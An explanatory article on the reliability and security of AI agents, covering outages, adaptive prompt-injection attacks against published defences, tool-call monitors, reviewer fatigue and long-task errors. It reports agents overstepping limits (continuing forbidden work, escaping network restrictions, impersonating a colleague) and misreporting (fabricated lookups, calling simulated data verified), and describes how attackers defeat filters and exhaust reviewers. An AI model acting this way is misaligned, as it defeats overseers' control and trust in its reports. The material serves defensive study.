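On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but all three services failing at once is unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports three different explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure issue at Anthropic and an outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. No public information had confirmed a common cause. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew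 Over 340,000 Reports*, the coding tool Cursor also had problems that day, which it blamed on Grok and Claude. Using models from several providers didn't keep Cursor fully running.

Many failures are much narrower. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving system over three months. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address where an application sends its requests. Engineers resolved many incidents by rerouting traffic or adding capacity, and only about 28% needed an urgent software fix. For failures like these, a second copy of the same model may be a better fallback than a different model, because the agent's behaviour stays the same.

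### Switching to another model

The harness has to notice a failure before it can switch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some hosted models returned a success code when the reply contained an error message or nothing at all. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe failures in the gateways that connect applications to several providers. In one case, the gateway garbled the contents of tool calls but passed every standard health check. A harness should therefore validate replies instead of relying on status codes.

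The second model also needs a record of what has happened so far. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 failures in the middle of conversations and then asked the replacement model about an earlier detail. The answer reflected that detail 99.2% of the time when their gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the user's latest message.

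The gap is weak evidence about existing products, because a model that never receives the earlier messages can't answer questions about them. Pandey and Singh call this setup the industry-standard approach, but they also say that LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, forwards the identical request, which would include the history if the application had sent it. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells a gateway. The answers were also graded by a language model.

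The test is still a useful warning about agents. A scheduling agent that loses its history might offer the same operating room to a second patient, and its reply would look normal. The test also measured only recall of one fact, which is much easier than finishing a half-completed task.

The harness can fail too. *Harness Resilience* (2026) points out that a provider may change, restrict or withdraw an agent product while the model underneath keeps working. The paper recommends portable context, a spare harness and written procedures for people to follow. It includes a plan for testing these ideas but reports no results.

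### Attackers who trip the safeguards on purpose

Every safeguard that stops an agent also gives attackers a way to stop it, as the forced alarms in the maintenance agent's tests showed. For example, an attacker might send a hospital hundreds of referral letters with obvious planted instructions. The monitor would block every one, but the coordinator would spend the day reviewing alarms.

An attacker may also want the fallback to take over. If the second model is easier to manipulate, or if an overworked clerk approves requests without reading them, the attacker can trigger an outage as the first step of a larger attack. The harness should therefore apply the same policy to the second model as to the first.

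A system's own response to failures can make an outage worse, even without an attacker. Pandey and Singh's gateway retried failed requests at fixed intervals. With 100 simultaneous conversations, the retries exceeded the fallback provider's rate limit, causing more failures and more retries until the fallback was locked out permanently. They solved this by making each client wait longer after every failure and adding a random delay so that clients no longer retried together. An attacker who can cause many failures at once could try to trigger the same cycle.

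Designers have three main ways to limit the damage, and each has a weakness:

- **Rate limits for each source.** If one sender's letters fail five checks in an hour, the harness can set that sender's mail aside and keep serving everyone else. An attacker can get around this with many addresses. If the harness doesn't authenticate senders, an attacker can also forge a real clinic's address and get the clinic blocked.
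- **Partial shutdown.** If attachments keep triggering alarms, the harness can stop opening attachments but still handle bookings that hospital staff enter. This works only if the designer has separated the functions beforehand.
- **Protected essential functions.** If the fallback provider accepts 100 requests a minute, the harness can reserve 30 for urgent bookings. Routine work then slows down during a flood, while urgent work continues. The attacker must not be able to mark a request as urgent, so that label has to come from authenticated staff.

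The hospital has to pay for the reserved capacity even though it sits idle on most days. The hospital also has to keep the urgent route independent of whatever the attacker can overload. If emergency bookings pass through the same inbox and coordinator as the referral letters, a flood of letters will delay the bookings too.

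## Do the safeguards hold against an attacker who adapts?

When the hospital's monitor blocks a malicious referral letter, the sender can write another one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. Someone willing to send a hundred emails will therefore probably get past a defence that stops 99% of attacks, even though that rate looks excellent.

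Real attempts aren't fully independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, facing an adaptive attacker who hid instructions in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Probably some cases resist almost every attempt, while others fail within a few. Even so, testing each case only once would have missed most of the risk.

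A deterministic monitor gives the same call the same verdict every time, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to propose a blocked call again. The attacker has to find a call that the policy permits or the monitor misclassifies, and if none exists, no number of attempts will succeed. A call that does get through will work whenever the model proposes it, and other attackers can copy it.

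### Why fixed attacks make a defence look better

A benchmark such as AgentDojo comes with attacks written before the defence existed. A defence can score well by recognising the wording of those attacks, but that doesn't help much once an attacker rewords them.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a deliberately simple defence: a language model that rewrites each tool result and leaves out anything suspicious. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero. They then tried stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, ending with an attacker that used feedback from the defence, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. Against PromptArmor, a similar published filter, the success rate rose from 8% for the ordinary attacks to 75.5% overall.

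Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have finished the task. After repairs to the benchmark, undefended GPT-4o completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%. ASB added the attacker's tools to the set that the agent had chosen, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its tools freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The large improvement that Progent's designers reported on ASB may therefore be weaker evidence of protection against prompt injection than it appears.

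### Twelve published defences

The best-known test of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting the attack to each one and using plenty of computing power. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

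Two of the defences change only the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together found successful attacks in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

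These results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how many attackers would manage it. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They also followed each defence's own test procedure, so the percentages can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that all 12 of those defences relied on prompting, training or filtering, and none on limiting what the agent may do. They tested ten defences, including four that do limit the agent's actions. Their attacker is also weaker and more ordinary. It can see only whether an attack worked, doesn't know which defence is running, and gets six rounds to improve its attack on each target.

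These are the results for some of the defences on three AgentDojo environments, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
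| ProtectAI | Deletes sentences that a classifier flags | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Has a language model remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, with a language model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
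| CaMeL | Plans before reading any untrusted text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The filters lost the most effectiveness against adaptive attacks. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but one AutoDojo bill got through because it contained no sentence that read like an instruction. It gave the attacker's account as the one to pay, and the agent paid it. The defences that limit actions remained about as effective as before, except for DRIFT, which uses a language model as one of its judges.

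AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required every attack it reported to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures in each row is the fairer one. Ma and colleagues also ran each test only once and gave no confidence intervals, so small differences are unreliable.

How the user phrases the request also affects the risk. Against PIGuard, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when the request was open, meaning the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text said. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 11% for both kinds of request on the three main models. For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that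 read data, which stops the attacker but can also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

### Have outsiders tested the deterministic defences?

Members of the AutoDojo team also helped design ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, but none of them built CaMeL or Progent, so AutoDojo is an independent test of those two designs. Across five models, CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of AutoDojo's attacks and Progent at most 7.7%. On AgentDyn, Progent let through 12.7% of attacks with GPT-4o-mini, and the agent completed under 7% of its tasks when there was no attack.

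Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point because they tried a single attack template on a weak model. The adapted attack also did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that a better one exists.

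The evidence isn't all favourable. In the rival team's tests described earlier, Progent hardly reduced the success of DTap's automated attacks.

Designers of monitors should worry about an attacker who reads the policy to find harmful actions it allows, or studies the monitor's code for cases it handles wrongly. None of these tests quite covers that. AutoDojo's attacker didn't know it faced a monitor and had no access to its rules. Tether's designers had an AI agent try to get around their monitor, but they were testing their own design.

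An attacker can also exploit whatever the monitor trusts. Narisetty and colleagues note that most designs treat everything the user types as trustworthy. If an attacker persuades a clerk to paste a paragraph from a letter into the request, the harness labels the paragraph as the clerk's own words, and every later check relies on that wrong label.

### Four monitors under one test

Most comparisons use each defence's own benchmark and definition of success. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested prompt-based defences, monitors and human approval on the same 13 tasks. The agent had 12 tools, including ones that sent email, ran commands and changed settings on simulated industrial equipment. A separate program inspected the agent's actions and judged whether the user's request authorised them.

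They built four monitors of increasing strictness and collected 33 attack variants, each of which would do harm if it ran. Then they counted how many each monitor would admit:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | Whether the task may use this tool | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | The arguments too | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, even when the attacker disguises them | 6 of 33 |
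| Task-bound permissions | Whether the request authorises this particular call, and whether the call would leak confidential data | 1 of 33 |

Both middle monitors are meant to check a call's arguments, but the simple one let through three times as many variants as the other. A buyer told only that a product "validates tool arguments" can't tell which of the two it resembles.

They also ran everything with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attacks for each combination of model and defence:

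| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B | Harmless tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning and marked text | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
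| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-bound permissions, marked text and a detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

With task-bound permissions in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%. The monitor let the call through in 1.3% and 7.7%, respectively. The larger model was better at ordinary work but also followed the attacker's instructions more often, as in AgentDojo's early tests.

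The monitor also helped the smaller model with its ordinary work. Without a monitor, the model took at least one unauthorised action in 40% of attack-free episodes. Task-bound permissions blocked all of these actions, and the model completed 71% of harmless tasks, up from 50%. Adding the detector lowered that share to 44%.

The attacks in this table were fixed, so its results are a poor basis for choosing a defence against an attacker who adapts. On the larger model, the detector stopped every attack and the monitor didn't, but detectors were among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. The two argument checkers look almost identical in the table because the models didn't disguise their arguments. The count of 33 variants shows how much the checkers differ when an attacker disguises the arguments.

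The low rates for task-bound permissions partly reflect the design of the test, because the monitor and the scoring program used the same list of authorised calls. An organisation writing its own policy would leave gaps. The models were also small, and Aljumaily and colleagues say their results don't cover frontier models.

### What the comparison simulated

No real model faced an adaptive attacker in this comparison. To study one, the researchers ran the same monitors, tools and scoring program but replaced the language model with a formula for how often it obeys. They simulated an attacker with up to 25 attempts, and then a fully compromised model that obeys every planted instruction and tries every variant:

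| Defence | Attacker with 25 attempts succeeds | Compromised model succeeds | Compromised model takes a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three prompt-based defences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 31% | 62% | 8% |
| Task-bound permissions | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| Task-bound permissions and human review | 3% | 9% | 0% |
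| Human review without a monitor | 64% | 100% | 100% |

A severe action is one the researchers rated at least 8 out of 10 for harm, such as running a shell command or changing a machine's settings.

The 100% figure for prompt-based defences against repeated attempts follows largely from an assumption that they weaken with every attempt, which the team's own measurements don't fully support. Using rates measured on real models, they calculated that an attacker with ten attempts would beat the prompt warning 91% of the time on the smaller model and 85% on the larger. For the detector, the figures were 38% and 0%. They also found that supposedly stronger attacks didn't consistently work better on the smaller model, although their formula assumed they would. One family of attacks worked half the time, while another that they had ranked as stronger worked 4% of the time.

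The results for monitors facing a compromised model are more solid because that model always obeys, so they don't depend on the formula. They do still depend on a complete policy. When another simulation gave each rule only an 80% chance of being present, the average harm that the compromised model did despite the task-bound monitor rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 10. At 60%, it reached 3.21.

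### Tired reviewers

An attacker can exploit approval fatigue, the tendency to stop examining requests when there are too many, by making the agent ask for approval repeatedly. Even a reviewer who never tires, but misses one bad request in ten, will approve at least one of 20 bad requests about 88% of the time.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who does tire. The chance of catching a bad request was

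h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of approval requests per harmless task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the attack. With 0.6 requests per harmless task, the reviewer catches the first bad request 74% of the time. After ten earlier requests this falls to 36%, and after 20 to 17%. The researchers chose these numbers themselves and didn't measure any real reviewers, so the useful part is the pattern.

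One remedy is a fixed approval budget. The harness counts the requests in each episode and, once the agent has used up its allowance, denies the rest without showing them to anybody. With human review as the only barrier against a compromised model, the simulation gave these results:

| Approval requests allowed per episode | Severe action gets through | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
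| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A small budget helps by limiting the attacker's chances, but it doesn't make the reviewer more careful, and 17.3% is still far too high for a machine that can injure someone. When task-bound permissions were also enforced, no severe action got through at any budget. As with token budgets, an attacker can stop legitimate work by using up the budget.

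Which actions were reviewed mattered more than how many. Reviewing only calls to the most dangerous tools added no protection, because the task-bound monitor had already blocked every harmful call of that kind. When reviewers also saw milder actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text, the average harm from a compromised model fell from 0.69 to 0.26. This broader review required about 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

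That arrangement relies on taint tracking, which marks a session as tainted once untrusted text enters it. When the researchers simulated a complete failure of tracking, harm returned to 0.69, because the monitor was still working. A design with only the hardened argument checks was more fragile. Showing its reviewers dangerous calls only in tainted sessions reduced their workload, but made their review depend on taint tracking. When tracking failed, the share of episodes with a severe action rose to 7.7%, compared with 1.7% if reviewers always saw those calls.

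### What a sound monitor still lets through

With the real models, every attack that got past the task-bound monitor occurred in the same task, writing a report on pressure readings. The monitor allowed the report because the user had authorised it, but planted text made the agent write false contents. For the larger model, 12 of 156 attacks succeeded, which equals one task in 13, so the attack on that report appears to have worked every time.

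Stricter argument checks can't fix this, because the tool, the file and the recipient are all correct. The same applies to an email the user asked for that contains a link to a fraudulent site. Catching either one requires judging the contents. A fixed program could compare the figures in a pressure report with the sensor log, but a paragraph explaining why the readings look normal needs review by another model, which an attacker may mislead, or by a person who knows the plant.

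The harm scores may understate how serious this is. Aljumaily and colleagues rated each action by its tool, so writing any file counts as 3 out of 10. That score is too low for a report whose wrong pressure reading leads an engineer to open a valve. Their scoring program also counted a report as falsified only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed reports that made the same false claim in other words.

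### Should designers strengthen the model or the system?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security guarantees should come from outside the model. Researchers tried for years to make image-recognition models resist manipulated pictures, but attackers kept getting through with little extra effort, and the paper expects the same to happen with language models. It claims three advantages for explicit policies. People can explain a refusal by pointing to a rule. They can check the rules and the monitor that enforces them against a specification, instead of testing only known attacks. They can also tighten a policy without losing earlier protection, because removing a permission never allows something that was previously forbidden, whereas retraining a model might.

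The case for more robust models is stronger than when most of these monitors appeared. In AutoDojo's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence carried out 1.8% of the adaptive attacks and completed 70.2% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. With CaMeL, it carried out 0.5% of the attacks but completed only 40.4% of its tasks. Many companies would not give up that many completed tasks for so small a reduction in successful attacks. A robust model also doesn't need anyone to write a policy, and it may notice a false report that a monitor has to allow.

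In reply, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models stop many attacks but gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user authorised will sometimes be wrong. A model may also behave differently when it repeats a task or when an attacker changes a few words. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can combine attacks on both. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded far more often with repeated attempts, which supports this argument. Haiku's 1.8% comes from an attacker with only six rounds to improve each attack.

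*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) offers some evidence that agents don't reliably obey safety instructions. Li and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5.2 900 risky tasks, each with an explicit restriction or order to stop. It carried on with the forbidden work in 63% of cases. Two sets of add-on safety skills reduced this only to 58% and 59%. In many failures the agent acknowledged the restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal. The study didn't test a monitor outside the agent, so its results support the criticism of model-level safeguards but don't show that such a monitor works.

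The paper recommends combining the two approaches. In the Qwen tests, the combined defence stopped every attack on both models. A robust model reduces how often the monitor has to refuse, and the monitor limits the damage when the model fails. The dispute is over which of them a designer can rely on in the worst case. The case for relying on the monitor is stronger for any harm that a rule can describe. For false or misleading content, the designer still depends mostly on the model and the reader.

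Another objection is that no containment will hold once agents are capable enough to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents provided some evidence for this in July, when they got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment was incomplete. The shared service could send requests that no monitor checked, and agents in supposedly separate runs could use it to exchange messages. On this account, the incident shows that designers must apply the old principles to every indirect route, not that the principles fail.

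The reply is fair, but it would fit almost any breach, since investigators can nearly always name a principle that somebody failed to apply. The objection is about whether people can learn to avoid such mistakes in building containment faster than agents learn to find them. The paper concedes that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A designer can make it easier by giving the agent fewer such services. A test machine with no network connection leaves little to check, but if the machine can download software, its containment can be no stronger than that of the download service.

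## Do the safeguards hold over long tasks?

The arithmetic that favours a persistent attacker also works against an honest agent with a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If a checker catches 90% of the errors and every retry succeeds, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good. The chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error then rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In effect, the agent can work ten times as long before the chance falls back to 37%, at 1,000 steps.

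More generally, if a step fails with probability e, the checker catches a share c of the errors and a retry succeeds with probability r, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − cr))ⁿ.

With e = 1% and n = 100, this gives:

| Errors the checker catches | Retries that succeed | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 37% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% |
| 50% | 100% | 61% |
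| 50% | 50% | 47% |

Retries often fail because the cause of the first error is still there. A model that misread a blurred invoice will probably misread it again.

The assumption of independent errors fits some tasks well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes tests on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models received an exact procedure and had to list more and more moves. Their accuracy fell as one would expect if small random errors accumulated.

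Office work is less uniform. Suppose 99 of the 100 steps each fail once in a thousand runs, while the last, which involves an ambiguous instruction, fails nine times in ten. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent completes only 9% of its tasks. The same checker and one retry raise this to only about 18%. If errors instead cluster in particular runs, the completion rate rises above 37%. For example, if half of all runs are free of errors and the other half fail on 2% of steps, the agent completes about 57% of tasks. The 37% is therefore not a forecast, and a designer needs to know how errors are distributed across steps and runs as well as how many there are.

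### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate depends on the length of the task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes for 50% success, but only about 15 minutes for 80%.

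If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of a task, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), or 19 minutes here. The measured 80% horizon is a little shorter. On the same assumption, the 99% horizon would be under a minute. This is only an extrapolation, but a company that lets an agent pay its bills needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

Horizons have grown quickly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would mean about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

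The Mythos figure is a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need many tasks longer than that. The current tasks are also mostly software work that a program can score. The hours measure how long the work takes a person, and an agent may take far less or more time, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for 16 hours.

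### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took a different route and left the model's error rate as it was. Their system, MAKER, solved Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In earlier tests by other researchers, leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves almost always failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER works like this:

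1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the present position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software throws away any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. The position in the winning answer goes into the next prompt.

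Step 3 discards rambling or malformed replies instead of repairing them because they are a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

If each vote is right with probability p, and a winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

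If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct (p = 99.9%), accepting the first answer at every step (k = 1) gives practically no chance of completing a million steps without error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of success to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so far longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

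The formula assumes that votes are independent and that each step has only one plausible wrong answer. The independence assumption held up well when Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, as it never got the same step wrong both times. A few steps in the full run were still much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting may also be less reliable on other tasks when a shared cause leads voters to make the same mistake, as happened with the three copies of a model that checked payments. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine voters. If each is normally wrong 10% of the time, but a shared cause raises that to 80% in one case out of 20, the majority is wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.09% without the shared cause. A wrong majority also looks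 convincing, because it usually includes seven or eight of the nine voters.

Voting also can't supply an ability the model lacks. *LEAD* (2026) used 32 votes per step on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. o4-mini was fairly good at choosing a move but less reliable at working out the resulting board, and this weakness limited the whole system.

### Tasks whose steps nobody can check

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate before paying for a million calls. The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly, but they wanted to test whether a chain of model calls could.

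An agent that negotiates with a supplier has none of these advantages. MAKER counts two votes as equal only if they match exactly, and two drafts of an email rarely do. A second model could judge whether the drafts mean the same thing, but this would add another source of error to every step. There is also no list of correct messages to check the agent's choices against, and a concession that looks sensible now may turn out to be a mistake when the contract arrives a month later.

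*DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how well something outside the model can verify an answer. Programming problems with a full set of tests can be verified best, school and competition mathematics are in the middle, and many open-ended tasks have no external verifier. For those, an agent has only weak internal signals, such as whether several attempts agree.

Larger steps don't help much. If each call has to get m moves right before a vote, whole sequences have to match, and the expected cost rises exponentially with m. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided finely enough. Their result is strong evidence that software can make a long, known procedure reliable, but weak evidence about work in which deciding what to do next is the hard part.

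### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this messier kind of work in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They open with a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

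The study covered 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. In 29 of the 88, a system called Magentic-One used one agent to direct others that browsed the web, read files and wrote code. In the other 59, a manager agent assembled a team of experts for each question. The remaining seven runs came from a second collection, MAD. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it and which controls could have caught it.

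In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Wang and colleagues cite another study, of 1,794 runs by coding agents, that also found that errors occurred early and became visible late. In 40 of the 95 Who&When runs, the first error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, it was a fabrication, such as a lookup that the agent never performed. In ten, an agent misread or ignored an observation. In another ten, the manager gave its team a garbled or altered version of the task.

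In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error also appeared early enough that it could have prevented the failure. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so they soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

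The sample included only failed runs, which exaggerates this last result. If an agent had noticed and repaired its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The study therefore can't show how often detection leads to repair in general, or how often successful runs contain ignored evidence.

### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each run, the study lists every control that could both have seen the error and acted on the affected state, and picks the most direct one:

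| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Goal and scope of the task, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Runtime policy | 30 | 3 |
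| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Coordination protocol between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Information-flow control | 4 | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

The ranking of safeguards against an agent's own errors is nearly the reverse of the ranking against prompt injection. Information-flow control and runtime policies work best against attackers, but they can catch few of these errors, because an agent that misreads a web page breaks no rule about data or permissions. An independent judge can catch the most, but it would usually be another language model and may make similar errors.

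Checkpoints do badly in the table partly because they can't detect errors. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs if somebody had known exactly when to go back. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions.

These are judgments about what would have helped, since the team never reran an agent with a control in place. Claude made the judgments by reading each run and filling in a record with 38 fields, and the study reports no human check of those records. The collection's own human labels offer some reassurance, because the step that people had marked as decisive was within one step of the one Claude chose in 52 of 88 runs. In 37 runs Claude put the error earlier, which can be consistent with the human label if the agent was acting on an already wrong belief at the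 decisive step. The runs also took place in sandboxes and almost never touched a shared system, so they contain hardly any payments or sent messages that somebody would have had to undo.

The most solid finding comes from a text search of the raw Who&When files, which needed no annotation. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the agents' work. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given. Who&When attributes 21 of these failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. A harness that failed closed would have reported that it had no answer.

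### The enforcement gap

A safety warning can stop an agent only if the harness acts on it. Yuhang Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Each agent wrote a plan, had the same model review it for safety, and then revised it. In one condition the harness logged the reviewer's warnings and carried on, while in the other any warning ended the run. The reviewer, tasks and attacks were the same in both.

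These are the attack success rates:

| Test | Warnings only logged | Warnings end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of runs, including open models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| 200 tasks, five models | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo tasks, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

In the main test, the 95% confidence intervals were 41% to 55% and 7% to 15%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Ending the run on a warning also stopped only four of 250 harmless runs. Much of what still got through did so because the software couldn't interpret the reviews. On the AgentDojo tasks, attacks on Grok-4 succeeded 47.3% of the time even with enforcement, because its reviews rarely contained a clear verdict and the software treated an unclear one as permission to continue. Ending the run on an unclear verdict would stop those attacks, but it would probably stop much of Grok-4's ordinary work too.

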